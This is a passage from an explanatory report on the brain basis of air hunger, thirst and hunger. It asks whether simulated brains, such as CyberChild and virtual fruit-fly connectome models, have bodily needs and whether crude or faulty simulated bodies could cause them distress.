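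Parsons, Egan and colleagues (2001), in *Neuroimaging evidence implicating cerebellum in the experience of hypercapnia*, found widespread activity in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. Once they separated the feeling of air hunger from the effects of carbon dioxide, only a small area near the cerebellum's midline was active with the feeling. They offer four explanations, ranging from an unconscious intention to get air to the control of emotion, but the scans do not show which is correct.

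Banzett's group later repeated its experiment with fMRI, using a ventilator to alternate between larger and smaller breaths. The smaller breaths caused air hunger when carbon dioxide was 41 mmHg. Similar changes in breath size caused none at 33 mmHg, so the researchers could separate air hunger from the feeling of taking smaller breaths. The anterior insula was active in all six volunteers.

In 2014 Andrew Binks and colleagues used a similar method to track the activity over time. They scanned eight volunteers while switching them every 90 seconds between comfortable breaths and breaths small enough to cause air hunger. Within the anterior insula, anterior cingulate and prefrontal cortex, activity peaked in under 30 seconds in some areas and after more than 40 seconds in others. Both patterns reversed when the larger breaths returned. The fast areas may be involved in noticing air hunger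 and the slow ones in sustaining it, although growing anxiety could also explain a slow response.

The periaqueductal gray, a small midbrain structure that helps to organise defensive behaviour, is hard to see on ordinary scans. *The cortical connectivity of the periaqueductal gray* describes an experiment with high-field MRI, in which a stronger magnet gives finer detail. Volunteers learned to expect a period of breathing against resistance, and one part of the periaqueductal gray became active while they waited for it. During the breathlessness itself, activity in the periaqueductal gray did not increase on average across the group, but activity in another part of it was related to how intense people said the breathlessness was. No activity there was related to their anxiety. Breathing against resistance takes a lot of effort, so these results may not apply to air hunger.

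These scans show where activity changes when people feel a need, but not whether a region produces the feeling, reacts to it or prepares the body to act. A region that shows no change may still matter, especially in the brainstem, where important groups of cells can be too small for a scanner to pick out. The insula also becomes active during pain, nausea and taste, so its activity alone can't identify air hunger. Studying people with brain damage is a better way to test whether a region is necessary for the feeling.

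### Damage to the insula

*Blunted perception of breathlessness in three cases of low grade insular-glioma* (Chapman, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that the insula contributes to air hunger. The researchers tested three people with slow-growing tumours of the insula, raising their carbon dioxide while they kept their breathing at its resting level. Once air hunger began, each extra mmHg of carbon dioxide raised their ratings by about 3 percent of the scale on average, compared with 11 percent in ten healthy people. The carbon dioxide level at which air hunger began was not clearly different between the groups, which suggests that the signal still reached the higher brain but had less effect there. One patient reported no air hunger. He knew something was wrong with his breathing, but said "it did not bother me at all".

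After surgery, one patient's sensitivity doubled and returned to the normal range, perhaps because the insula on the other side had taken over. Another patient's fell almost to zero, and she no longer felt breathless at rest. The man who had felt no air hunger before surgery could no longer tolerate the restricted breathing, even before the researchers added carbon dioxide.

Three patients is a very small sample. They were older than the healthy volunteers and took anti-seizure drugs, which might dull sensation, although the patient who recovered was still taking the same drug. In the man who felt nothing, the tumour had also spread into the amygdala. Chapman and colleagues suggest that a working insula is essential for air hunger to be unpleasant, but their results can't establish this because each patient still had an undamaged insula on the other side.

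The amygdala doesn't seem to be essential for this distress. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues gave a breath of 35 percent carbon dioxide to three people who had lost both amygdalae to a rare disease. All three panicked, including a woman who had shown no fear of snakes, spiders or horror films.

An earlier study of the insula is harder to interpret. *Reduced perception of dyspnea and pain after right insular cortex lesions* (Schön and colleagues, 2008) compared four patients with damage to the right insula and four healthy people. The patients found breathing against resistance less unpleasant and tolerated painful cold for longer. *No evidence for reduction in dyspnea following lesions of the right insula* (Adams, Lansing and colleagues, 2009) disputed the result on breathing. Chapman and colleagues explain that the patients were already breathless before the test and that the comparison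 counted only the increase from that starting point. The pain result is also in doubt, because *Roles of the insular cortex in the modulation of pain* (Starr and colleagues, 2009) found that two people with extensive insular damage rated painful stimuli as more intense than healthy people of their age did.

The strongest evidence against Craig comes from patients who have lost both insulae. Damasio and colleagues report that all aspects of feeling were intact in a patient after a herpes infection of the brain had destroyed both insulae. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a patient with extensive damage to both insulae, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala who still felt pain and found it unpleasant. This case is especially difficult for Craig's account, in which the anterior cingulate is the source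 of motivation. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) found that self-awareness can also survive damage of this kind.

Those who place the distress in the insula can answer that some of its tissue may have survived, or that other parts of the cortex took over in the years after the illness. Feelings could also weaken without disappearing. Two of Chapman's patients still felt air hunger, with little more than a third of normal sensitivity, and a casual question about breathlessness might not have revealed the loss. The evidence best fits the view that the insula makes air hunger stronger or more unpleasant but is not its only source.

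The largest study of hunger, *Lesions involving the insula are associated with reduced appetite and weight loss* (Lyu, Bruss and colleagues, 2026), covers 358 people with brain damage, mostly from strokes. About a third of them had less appetite than before, and about a quarter had more. Loss of appetite was most strongly linked to damage to the posterior insula. But the whole pattern of damage explained only about 13 percent of the differences in appetite, and no single point in the brain passed the statistical test. The researchers measured appetite with one item from a depression questionnaire, which cannot separate the discomfort of hunger from an interest in food.

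Some patients may feel a need but be unable to report it. In *Diminished ability to interpret and report internal states*, Hebben, Corkin and colleagues (1985) tested H.M., who could no longer form new memories after surgeons removed the inner part of both temporal lobes. He rarely mentioned pain, hunger or thirst. He may have felt less than other people, or he may have had trouble interpreting what he felt. If a partial emulation never complained, the same two explanations would be possible.

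### People and animals without a cortex

Children with hydranencephaly are born with fluid where most of the cerebral hemispheres should be. In 1999 Alan Shewmon and colleagues described four children with almost no cortex. According to Denton and colleagues, these children could tell familiar people from strangers, had musical preferences, and learned associations. Two had a thin, badly scarred remnant of cortex, which Shewmon's team thought could not account for everything the children did.

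Merker relied on such cases and on a week spent with five affected children and their families. The children smiled and laughed in response to events around them. Merker also cited a 1926 report of a girl who smiled although she had no working brain tissue above the brainstem.

None of this directly concerns thirst or air hunger. Merker and Denton therefore began asking parents and carers whether the children became agitated when a drink was late and calmed down after drinking. Some answers suggested that they did, but these enquiries were unpublished when Denton and colleagues wrote their review. Denton and colleagues concede that a lack of water might cause general agitation without conscious thirst. They find the quick calming more suggestive, since the children's bodies could not yet have absorbed the water. But fast relief signals from the mouth and throat could produce the same timing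 without conscious thirst.

Some food-related behavior can survive extensive damage to the cortex. In 1937 Philip Bard and David Rioch described four cats from which they had removed nearly all the neocortex. One of them lived for more than two years. When she smelled fish, she sniffed, licked and moved about with her head near the floor, most intensely if she had gone without food for some time. After a hearty meal, the same smell had no effect. Unless the food was right in front of her, she found it only by chance. Bard and Rioch did not report any deliberate search for food or record how she drank.

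The behavior of these children and cats could reflect simple feelings of need or complex reflexes. The evidence is also hard to apply to emulations, because a child who develops without a cortex may have a brainstem that does more than an adult's. Adults who suddenly lose most of their cortex, for example after a cardiac arrest, often show no sign of awareness. An emulation that copied only the lower parts of an adult brain would resemble these adults more than the children.

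Patients who show no sign of awareness may still feel distress. Panksepp and colleagues argued in 2007 that patients in a vegetative state might feel thirst when doctors withdraw fluids, because the basic circuits for thirst usually survive. They thought patients could have this feeling without being able to reflect on it. There is no accepted way to test this.

### The alarm and the body estimate in mice

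Both Craig and Damasio give the parabrachial nucleus an important role, and experimenters have now studied some of its cells in mice. The neuroscientist Richard Palmiter describes one group, which contains the signalling molecule CGRP, as a general alarm. These cells respond to threats as different as painful heat, itch and illness, and send signals to the amygdala and other regions. Kaur and colleagues silenced cells of the same kind in the experiment in which mice slept through a rise in carbon dioxide.

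This alarm differs from hunger and thirst. In 2013 Palmiter's laboratory found that activating the CGRP cells in the parabrachial nucleus stopped mice from eating, and that the mice starved if the stimulation continued. Ryan lists the nucleus among the regions that mainly restrain drinking. It seems to use different groups of cells to handle signals of danger and signals that the animal has had enough. Its total activity would therefore be a poor measure of distress in an emulation.

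In 2025 Nitsan Goldstein, Nicholas Betley and colleagues identified cells in the parabrachial nucleus, a part of the brainstem, that become more active after an injury and seem to sustain long-lasting pain in mice. Hunger, thirst and signs of a predator made these cells less active and reduced the mice's pain behavior. So an urgent need can suppress pain partly through the brainstem, but the experiment does not show where in the brain the feeling of pain or need arises.

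The insula, by contrast, seems to combine information about the body's present state with a prediction of its future state. Yoav Livneh and colleagues concluded this in 2020 after recording from insular cells in hungry and thirsty mice. As the mice ate or drank, the pattern of activity changed gradually, in step with their bodies' recovery. A cue that food or water was coming briefly shifted the pattern towards the one that normally followed eating or drinking.

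The researchers then activated the AgRP neurons or the thirst cells of mice that had already eaten or drunk enough. The mice began to seek food or water again, but the background activity in their insulae remained typical of a sated mouse. Since mice will work to end artificial thirst, a mouse can probably be in an unpleasant state of thirst while its insula shows no sign of a lack of water.

That would be a serious problem for the idea that the insula produces thirst, but Livneh's team tested whether the mice sought food and water, not whether they disliked the stimulation. Craig also thought that the pathway from the body to the insula is much better developed in primates than in rodents, so the mouse insula may be a poor guide to the human insula.

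### Which regions are necessary, and which are enough?

The sensors that start these feelings are normally necessary, but something else could imitate their signals, as light does in the mouse experiments. The upper brainstem is also necessary, but damage there often causes a coma, which removes every feeling. Researchers therefore can't easily tell whether the brainstem produces distress or just keeps the rest of the brain awake enough to feel it.

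The insula is probably not necessary for unpleasant bodily feelings in general. The evidence is fairly good for pain, where distress has persisted after damage to both insulae, and weaker for air hunger, where the best test involved three people with insula damage on one side. Losing the insula might make air hunger milder, but it isn't safe to assume that the feeling would disappear.

Nobody has shown that any one region is sufficient to produce the distress. Seizures that begin in the insula can make people feel their throat tighten, and electrical stimulation of the anterior cingulate makes monkeys drink a few minutes later. In 16 patients who had electrodes in the thalamus to treat tremor, switching on the stimulation reduced air hunger by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. These results show that activity in each region can change a feeling or an urge, but only while the rest of the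 brain could still respond.

The smallest set of structures that could plausibly produce the distress is the brainstem, hypothalamus and thalamus working together. The behavior of children without a cortex makes this a serious possibility, but it doesn't prove that they feel thirst or air hunger. If a complete emulation could suffer, one that lacked only the insula probably could too, and one that lacked the whole cortex might.

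An emulated cortex without a brainstem is the hardest case to judge. No person has ever been awake in that condition, because the cortex depends on the brainstem for arousal. Software could supply the arousal and send the insula the signals that normally accompany suffocation. On Craig's view that might be enough to cause air hunger, but on Merker's view the part of the brain that produces the feeling would be missing.

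## What bodies have simulated brains been given so far?

Programmers have mostly given simulated brains bodies that can move and sense their surroundings but have almost nothing inside. A few models include food or energy. By their makers' descriptions, no prominent model includes breathing or a need for water. The best-known example, a virtual fruit fly from 2026, eats when it tastes sugar, whether or not it has just eaten. The model with the most explicit hunger is very simple and more than twenty years old.

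### CyberChild

Rodney Cotterill's *CyberChild* (2003) describes a computer simulation of a human infant, meant as a tool for finding the brain activity that accompanies consciousness. The model followed the known circuitry of the mammalian nervous system but reduced its groups of neurons to units that were either on or off. It had two senses, hearing and touch, and muscles for making sounds, feeding and controlling the bladder. Cotterill chose these functions because they matter in the earliest stages of life.

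CyberChild also had something like hunger. Its pain receptors responded when stomach milk and blood sugar were both too low. Because both conditions had to hold, a feed could stop the signal as soon as the stomach filled, before blood sugar recovered. Food in a mouse's stomach quietens its hunger cells in a similar way. CyberChild's pain receptors also responded to a full bladder and an unchanged diaper. If Cotterill had left out the pain receptors, CyberChild would have had no hunger, whereas a real infant without them would still get hungry.

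Cotterill hoped to detect consciousness by watching how the infant behaved and whether it acquired new reflexes as it developed. He thought the ability to acquire new reflexes was the evolutionary advantage of being conscious. The project was at a very early stage in 2003. Cotterill reported no hint of consciousness so far, but saw no fundamental reason why it could not appear. Gamez (2008), in *Progress in machine consciousness*, cites the idea as a way people might create consciousness without understanding what causes it.

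Anders Sandberg later raised concerns about CyberChild in an opinion piece for New Scientist. The model had only 21 neurons in each brain region, but the regions formed a fairly complex network. Sandberg thought this made it more meaningful as an organism than Spaun, a problem-solving model with 2.5 million neurons and hardly any body. He wanted modellers to stop assuming by default that a simulation cannot feel anything.

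There is little reason to think that CyberChild felt anything. Learning new reflexes is weak evidence of consciousness, since very simple programs can do it. The design is still troubling, because Cotterill was trying to produce consciousness in a system that signalled its needs as pain. If he had succeeded, hunger might have been among the first things the simulated infant felt.

### What the roadmaps ask of a body

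Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, distinguish an "adequate" simulated body, which supplies enough of the right information for the emulation to function and act, from a "convincing" one, which feels almost the same as the original. They argue that early emulations need only an adequate body, so the body should not be a major bottleneck.

The chapter on the body in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* is mostly about mechanics. They describe a model with 200 rigid bones that ran on an ordinary workstation, and they estimate that simulating about 600 muscles in fine detail would take around a hundred trillion operations per second. In one short paragraph on chemistry, they write that simple medical models can already reproduce the blood's oxygen level, which might be enough to give an emulation the right feedback when it exerts itself. Developers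 could add similarly simple models of nutrients and hormones if they wanted a realistic response to hunger and eating. Elsewhere, the roadmap lists the lungs' stretch receptors among the sensors whose signals a simulated body would have to convert into nerve impulses.

These suggestions cover several of the signals behind air hunger and hunger, but the chapter doesn't mention carbon dioxide or the concentration of the blood. It also treats hunger as optional, although an emulated brain would already contain the circuits for it.

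"Adequate" is a standard for whether the emulation works, and an emulation could work while feeling terrible. Sandberg and Bostrom do say that a convincing simulated environment might be necessary if the long-term mental health of emulated people or other mammals is at stake. Shortage of breath is harder to bear than a dull room, so the same argument applies at least as strongly to the body.

Seventeen years later, experts still disagreed about how much body an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues describe views ranging from the belief that an emulation must include the whole body and nervous system to the belief that developers can isolate the brain, or even a single region such as the cortex. They list hormones and ion concentrations among the things that might be necessary, and think only building and testing models will settle the question.

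A generic body, the same for every emulation, would be a compromise between these positions. It would be much easier to make than a copy of each person's organs, and brains can adapt. Sandberg and Bostrom expected new emulations to need time to learn to use unfamiliar bodies, which assumes they could learn. But a brain is adjusted to the chemistry of its own body. The ventilator patients who were used to low carbon dioxide, for example, took days to adjust to a normal level. So a generic skeleton probably wouldn't cause homeostatic distress, but generic blood chemistry might need adjusting to each brain. This is an inference from physiology, and nobody has tested it on an emulation.

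None of the criteria that Zanichelli and colleagues use to compare brain models measures the body's internal state, though neuromodulation comes closest. Schons, who co-wrote that report, says in *Building Brains on a Computer* that any viable emulation must include modulatory systems such as hormones, among other parts, and that no existing model has all of those parts.

### How a virtual fly brain works

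Fruit flies are the most complex animals for which researchers have a complete wiring map, or connectome, of the adult brain. FlyWire, a project that combined AI tracing with human proofreading, published one for a female fly in 2024. The map covers 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another.

The same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how little they added to it. Every neuron in the model is the same simple unit. It has a voltage that incoming signals push up or down and that otherwise leaks back to a resting value. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and passes a signal to the neurons it connects to. All the neurons share one resting voltage, one threshold, one time constant and one delay. The strength of each connection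 follows a single rule:

*connection strength = number of synapses × (+1 or −1) × one global constant*

A connection's sign is positive if the first neuron excites the second and negative if the first inhibits the second. Software predicts the sign from the appearance of the synapses. Shiu's team found the global constant by trial and error.

To test the model, the researchers switched on its sugar-sensing neurons and let the activity spread. According to Schons, the result matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced one act of feeding and one of grooming. The researchers kept most of the virtual brain silent so that it would not interfere. They also switched on the water-sensing neurons, so the model can respond to the taste of water, although it cannot be short of water.

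It is surprising that such a crude model works at all. Mineault thinks it works because fly brains are all wired much alike, and because their wiring provides much of what the mammalian cortex gets from learning. If that is right, the same method would probably work less well for a human brain.

Shiu's model had no body. Other researchers had built a simulated fly body, called NeuroMechFly, from an X-ray scan of a real fly. It has 87 joints and simulated vision and smell. It runs in MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates forces, collisions and movement.

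### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a fly brain model controlling this body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's announcement, which presented the fly as the first complete brain emulation to produce several behaviors in a body. The company's own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest and describes a work in progress that joins existing models together. The brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds of simulated time:

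1. Events in the virtual world switch on the matching sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg, for example, activates taste neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how the activity spreads.
3. The software reads the activity of a few output neurons and turns it into commands. Two types of neuron steer, another sets the walking speed, others start grooming, and a motor neuron of the proboscis (the fly's mouthpart) starts feeding.
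4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses.

In the video, the fly follows taste cues towards slices of banana. Virtual dust builds up on it and activates touch neurons in its antennae, so it stops to groom itself. Then it walks on and starts to eat.

Much of this comes from outside the wiring map. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The team set by hand how strongly each sense drives the brain and how strongly the brain drives the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, but the model uses only a handful. Eon Systems calls the simulated fly's vision somewhat "decorative" because it has so little effect on behavior.

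Eon also writes that internal state and hormonal changes are "largely missing" from the model, and lists hunger and satiety among the things that change how real flies respond. It doesn't mention a gut or a store of energy. When the simulated fly "eats", it moves its mouthparts in response to a taste but takes in nothing.

The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how critics responded to Eon's fly. Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected the same kind of fly body to a model of a nematode worm's roughly 300-neuron nervous system. They trained an artificial network to translate between the two, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that a random network might do as well, and that nobody could tell whether Eon's fly was better because the company had not published the details. Shiu conceded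 that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

The criticism is convincing for walking, because Eon's trained controllers would produce it whatever brain was connected to them. It is less convincing for feeding, because the path from sugar taste to the proboscis runs through the mapped wiring, and Shiu had earlier checked that path against real flies.

Outsiders without a laboratory could also rebuild part of the demonstration. The blog post *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes connecting an earlier release of the brain code to NeuroMechFly in about three days, which produced five seconds of a simulated fly shuffling forwards in small hops.

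### The male fly map and the hobby projects

On 3 September 2026, Google Research, Janelia and other partners released a map of a male fly's nervous system, with about 166,000 neurons. Unlike the FlyWire brain map, it includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so programmers can follow signals from the brain to the motor neurons instead of guessing what each command from the brain does.

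Within weeks, people had connected the fruit fly connectome to robots and to video games, including Doom, Minecraft, Super Mario 64 and the virtual-reality rhythm game Beat Saber. *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (Webb, 2026) points to a list of hundreds of such projects. One Reddit user suggested that people were torturing the virtual fly.

Mineault looked for the source code of these projects and concluded that most do not show a brain sensing, deciding and acting. The creator of the Beat Saber fly acknowledged that it had learned one track and could not play others, so it hardly used what it saw. Other projects put a flexible learning program on top of the map, and that program produces most of the behavior. Mineault says flatly that nobody has uploaded a fly, that the virtual brains are not conscious, and that nobody is tormenting them. The code is good evidence for the first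 claim, but the other two also depend on what it takes for a machine to feel, which we can't learn from source code alone.

*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes one of the more careful builds. It simulates all 166,700 neurons with the settings from Shiu's model, in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and runs faster than real time on a graphics card. A webcam supplies vision, and the motor neurons drive a small walking machine. Motion sensors on the machine feed back into the fly's senses of balance and leg position. These signals carry information about the body's posture and movement, but not about fuel, water or air.

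Matt Webb, a technology writer, thinks the simulated fly is probably not sentient but still feels uneasy about the projects. If people treat a copy of a living fly's brain as a toy, they may later do the same with a copy of a cat's. Webb also sees a small chance that future sentient software will descend from the map of the fly's brain. Webb does not want the experiments to stop, only for people to begin practising some respect. This argument is about habits, and it holds even if Mineault is right about today's flies.

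### Hunger as a number

Two simpler models do include a need for food. Neither is an emulation, but they show how programmers usually represent one.

*Implementing Goal-Directed Foraging Decisions of a Simpler Nervous System in Simulation* (Brown, Caetano-Anollés and colleagues, 2018) describes Cyberslug, a virtual sea slug based on experiments with the nervous system of a real species. Its "Nutrition" variable starts at 0.8, falls with every time step and rises by 0.3 whenever the slug eats. A formula converts this variable into satiation, on a scale from about 0 to 1, which the program combines with smell and memory into an overall appetite. The slug turns towards its prey when appetite is above 0.245 and away when it is below.

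In these few equations, Cyberslug's hunger is just a number that changes its behavior. Like real sea slugs, a very hungry Cyberslug attacks a noxious kind of prey that it has learned to avoid, and a full one turns away from prey that it normally likes. Brown and colleagues did not explicitly model pain.

The simulated fly larvae in *Larvaworld*, a virtual laboratory, have a more realistic store of energy. They gain energy by eating and use it for growth and upkeep, following equations fitted to the size, weight and development of real larvae. Users can starve a larva for a set time before testing it and choose among several rules that link its energy to its behavior. Hunger is still a number, calculated from what the larva has eaten and how it has grown.

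| Model | Food or energy | Water | Breathing or blood gases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotterill's CyberChild | Stomach milk and blood sugar | A full bladder, but no thirst described | None described |
| Cyberslug, by Brown and colleagues | One number | None | None |
| *Larvaworld* | Energy budget | None described | None described |
| The virtual fly from Eon Systems | None described | None described | None described |
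| The walking machine in *Fly Rig Anatomy* | None described | None described | None described |

None of the models in the table could be used to test whether a detailed brain responds to a simulated shortage of air, water or food. The models with the most detailed brains simulate the least inside the body, and those with some internal chemistry or energy have very simple brains or none. Somebody may well have added an energy meter to one of the hundreds of hobby projects.

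Flies would be a poor test of air hunger because they have no lungs. Air reaches their tissues through tubes that open along the sides of the body. Schons describes a 2024 human-scale simulation at Fudan University in China that had 86 billion neurons and ran for about five minutes of simulated time on 14,000 graphics processors. The researchers had to guess its wiring from an MRI scan a million times too coarse to show single cells. Giving that model lungs would have revealed little about air hunger, because guessed wiring is unlikely to reproduce the brainstem's circuits for breathing.

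### The fly's own hunger and thirst cells

Real flies have cells that could link a detailed brain model to a body with needs. In 2016 Nicholas Jourjine, Kristin Scott and colleagues identified four neurons that respond to both hunger and thirst. They are called interoceptive subesophageal zone neurons, or ISNs, after the subesophageal zone, the region of the fly's brain where they lie, which handles taste and feeding. A hormone that signals low nutrients makes them more active, while a rise in the concentration of the fly's body fluid makes them less active. Switching them on makes a fly consume more sugar and less water, and silencing them does the reverse.

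The wiring map includes the ISNs, and in 2023 Scott's group used it to trace their connections to a network of hormone-releasing neurons. In a model like Shiu's, however, the ISNs are the same simple units as every other neuron, and only other neurons can drive them. The model has no hormone to excite them and no body fluid to become concentrated, so their activity does not indicate whether the virtual fly needs food or water.

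The model's ISNs stay silent when they receive no input. Silent ISNs promote drinking in a living fly, but they probably don't make the virtual fly permanently thirsty, because a neuron in this kind of model fires only when something excites it. If the cells that the ISNs normally inhibit are silent too, removing the inhibition changes nothing. A model whose neurons fired spontaneously, as many real neurons do, might behave differently.

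A programmer could imitate hunger by switching on the ISNs by hand. The level of hunger would again be a number that someone had typed in, although its effects would spread through wiring copied from a real brain. For hunger to rise and fall with the body's needs, the simulated body would have to track at least its nutrient levels and the concentration of its fluid, and pass both to the ISNs.

Hormones would be harder to add. McKim et al. (2026), in *Synaptic connectome of a neurosecretory network in the Drosophila brain*, mapped the connections that carry sensory information to the fly's hormone-releasing cells. But hormones then travel through the body fluid and act on any cell with the right receptors. A wiring map doesn't show which cells respond to each hormone, so modellers would need separate data for that.

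## How could a crude or faulty simulated body cause this distress?

A simulated body could send the emulated brain wrong signals or fail to respond when the brain acts on them. Either fault could put the brain in a state that, in an animal, would accompany homeostatic distress. Whether an emulation in that state would feel anything is a separate question.

What follows is inference from people and animals. Nobody has built an emulation with lungs or a gut to test it on, and there seems to be no published study of what a faulty simulated body would do to an emulated brain. The closest work is a thought experiment in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) about an emulation called Emma, whose developers start by setting many of its parameters to averages from thousands of scanned brains. At first, Emma's processing is so incoherent that it is unclear whether it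 could be conscious. But these faults are all in the brain, and the scenario includes no lungs, blood or gut. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* remarks that Sandberg's plan to leave out pain signals assumes that pain is the only source of suffering, but it does not discuss breath, water or food.

### Missing signals

Programmers who leave out a bodily signal still have to give the brain some value in its place, and the easiest is zero. The effect depends on which signal is set to zero. An oxygen pressure of zero would be an extreme shortage, so simulated carotid bodies, the oxygen sensors in the neck, would fire at their maximum rate. If the programmers left out the carotid bodies themselves, the nerve that carries their signals would be silent, much as it is when oxygen is plentiful.

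| Need | Signals whose absence resembles a lack | Signals whose absence resembles plenty |
|---|---|---|
| Air | Lung stretch; oxygen pressure in the blood | Carbon dioxide pressure in the blood; firing of the nerve from the carotid bodies |
| Water | Blood volume and pressure; water passing through the mouth | Blood concentration; angiotensin |
| Food | Leptin and insulin; calories in the gut | Ghrelin |

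The best evidence that the brain can treat a missing signal as a shortage comes from hunger. Children born without working leptin are extremely hungry however much fat they carry. For air hunger, the obvious signal to consider is lung stretch, which the vagus nerves carry to the brain. Dempsey and Welch (2023), in *Control of Breathing*, report that blocking these nerves makes people and animals breathe more slowly and deeply. An emulation without stretch signals would probably breathe the same way and get less relief from each breath. This might not be enough to cause air hunger, because heart-lung transplants cut the same nerves and patients don't normally have constant air hunger afterwards. Missing stretch signals would probably matter most when something else had already increased the drive to breathe.

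A simulated blood volume of zero could make the brain thirsty if the simulated kidneys responded by producing angiotensin. A missing signal from the mouth would not cause thirst, but it would remove the quick relief that comes from drinking.

The brain fails to respond to a real shortage when a missing signal looks the same as a signal of plenty. Dempsey and Welch describe experiments in which researchers gave a dog's only working carotid body a separate supply of blood, high in oxygen and low in carbon dioxide. The dog breathed too little, and carbon dioxide built up in the rest of its body. Its breathing stayed low even though the sensors in its brain were exposed to the rising acidity. When the researchers restored normal blood to the carotid body after 25 minutes, breathing rose by 60 percent. A false signal of plenty from one sensor can therefore weaken the response to a true signal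 from another.

Something similar happens in the patients without carotid bodies whom Bailey and colleagues discuss, in children with congenital central hypoventilation, and in people who have lost their thirst. The effect would probably be smallest for hunger, since mice bred without ghrelin eat almost normally.

In a living body, failing to signal a lack of air, water or food can be fatal. An emulation has no tissue that could die, so the same fault might do it no harm.

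### A lack that no action can relieve

A simulated body with an upper limit on breathing could accidentally recreate the conditions researchers use to cause air hunger. In these experiments, researchers have to stop people from relieving it themselves, as the participants in *Self-control of level of mechanical ventilation to minimize CO2 induced air hunger* did by turning up their ventilator. The volunteers in *Inhaled furosemide for relief of air hunger versus sense of breathing effort* breathed in time with a metronome from a three-litre bag. Gas flowed into the bag at a set rate, which limited how much they could breathe. The researchers then added carbon dioxide and coached the volunteers not to suck hard on the bag when it collapsed.

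If a simulated body had an upper limit on the size of its breaths, the emulation might be comfortable at rest but feel air hunger when the body climbed a flight of stairs. *Air Hunger* reproduces data from 26 patients with pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs) who showed a similar pattern. They pedalled an exercise bicycle as the load steadily increased, and chose the words that best described their breathing. The share who chose air hunger rose suddenly at the point where they could no longer take larger breaths.

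A body that ignored breathing commands altogether would be worse. The simulated lungs would never expand, and if the software also tracked carbon dioxide, the drive to breathe would keep rising.

The simplest cause of thirst or hunger would be a virtual world without water or food. Less obviously, the emulation might be able to drink and eat without anything reaching its simulated blood. Any relief would then be brief, as in sham drinking and sham feeding. If the software also left out the sensations of the mouth, drinking would bring no relief at all. A person without water dies within days, but an emulation's thirst could stay at its worst for as long as the program ran.

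### A wrong constant

Small numerical errors matter most for air, and here the arithmetic is simple. Dempsey and Welch set out the relationship between carbon dioxide and breathing:

*PaCO2 = 0.863 × carbon dioxide output ÷ alveolar ventilation*

Carbon dioxide output is how much carbon dioxide the body gets rid of, in millilitres per minute. Alveolar ventilation is how much fresh air, in litres per minute, reaches the parts of the lungs that exchange gases with the blood. The number 0.863 converts the units.

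Suppose an emulated adult at rest produces 200 ml of carbon dioxide a minute and has an alveolar ventilation of 4.3 litres a minute. The equation gives a carbon dioxide pressure of 0.863 × 200 ÷ 4.3, or 40 mmHg, which is normal. If the simulated lungs deliver 20 percent less air than they should, ventilation falls to 3.44 litres a minute and carbon dioxide settles at 50 mmHg.

If the brain could make the simulated body breathe harder, it would correct nearly all of this error. A healthy adult typically breathes roughly 2 litres a minute more for each extra mmHg of carbon dioxide. Making up for the faulty lungs would take only about 1.1 litres a minute more than usual, so carbon dioxide would settle about half a mmHg above normal, well below the level at which people notice air hunger.

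If the software fixed the size and rate of breaths, the brainstem's signals to breathe more would have no effect, and carbon dioxide would stay at 50 mmHg. In the laboratory, volunteers on a ventilator with fixed settings began to feel air hunger at an average of 43 mmHg and found it intolerable at 50. The table applies those results to smaller errors, assuming that air hunger rises evenly between the two levels.

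| Air delivered, as a share of the correct amount | PaCO2 | Predicted air hunger if breathing is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 40 mmHg | None |
| 93 percent | 43 mmHg | Barely noticeable |
| 90 percent | 45 mmHg | About a quarter of the scale |
| 85 percent | 47 mmHg | About 60 percent of the scale |
| 80 percent | 50 mmHg | Intolerable |

These figures are only averages. The volunteers were also getting twice their resting amount of air, so the stretching of their lungs gave them more relief than an emulation taking small breaths would get. An emulation at 50 mmHg might therefore be worse off than the volunteers. If the simulated lungs expanded normally and only the gas exchange was wrong, the stretch signals would still be normal.

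The further a simulated body's ventilation falls below the correct level, the more each further drop raises PaCO2. In Dempsey and Welch's example, a person produces 250 ml of carbon dioxide a minute. Cutting that person's ventilation by 1.1 litres a minute raises PaCO2 from 40 to 50 mmHg. A further cut of 0.7 litres raises it to 60, and another 0.6 litres to 70. A real body stores carbon dioxide in its blood and tissues, so the pressure climbs over minutes when someone stops breathing. A program that relied on the equation alone would divide by zero whenever the emulation held its breath, and might crash or produce an absurdly high pressure.

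Other mistakes in the same equation would have similar effects. Setting carbon dioxide output at 250 ml instead of 200 would also give 50 mmHg. A programmer who forgot the 0.863 would get 46.5 mmHg, halfway between the noticeable and intolerable levels. If a gentle walk doubled the emulation's carbon dioxide output while its breathing stayed fixed, PaCO2 would reach 80 mmHg.

Small errors could also cause thirst. If a programmer rounded the normal blood concentration of 290 mOsm/kg up to 300, the emulation would be at the point where people begin to drink. In a body with 42 litres of water, a typical amount for a man, drinking about 1.5 litres would bring the concentration back to 290. But if the concentration were a constant in the code, drinking would not change it.

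Hunger has no comparably sharp threshold. A standard simulated body might give a heavier person's brain much less leptin than it was used to. The brain might respond as it does to weight loss, with a lasting increase in appetite. Nobody can yet estimate how large the error would have to be to have this effect.

### Brain and body out of step

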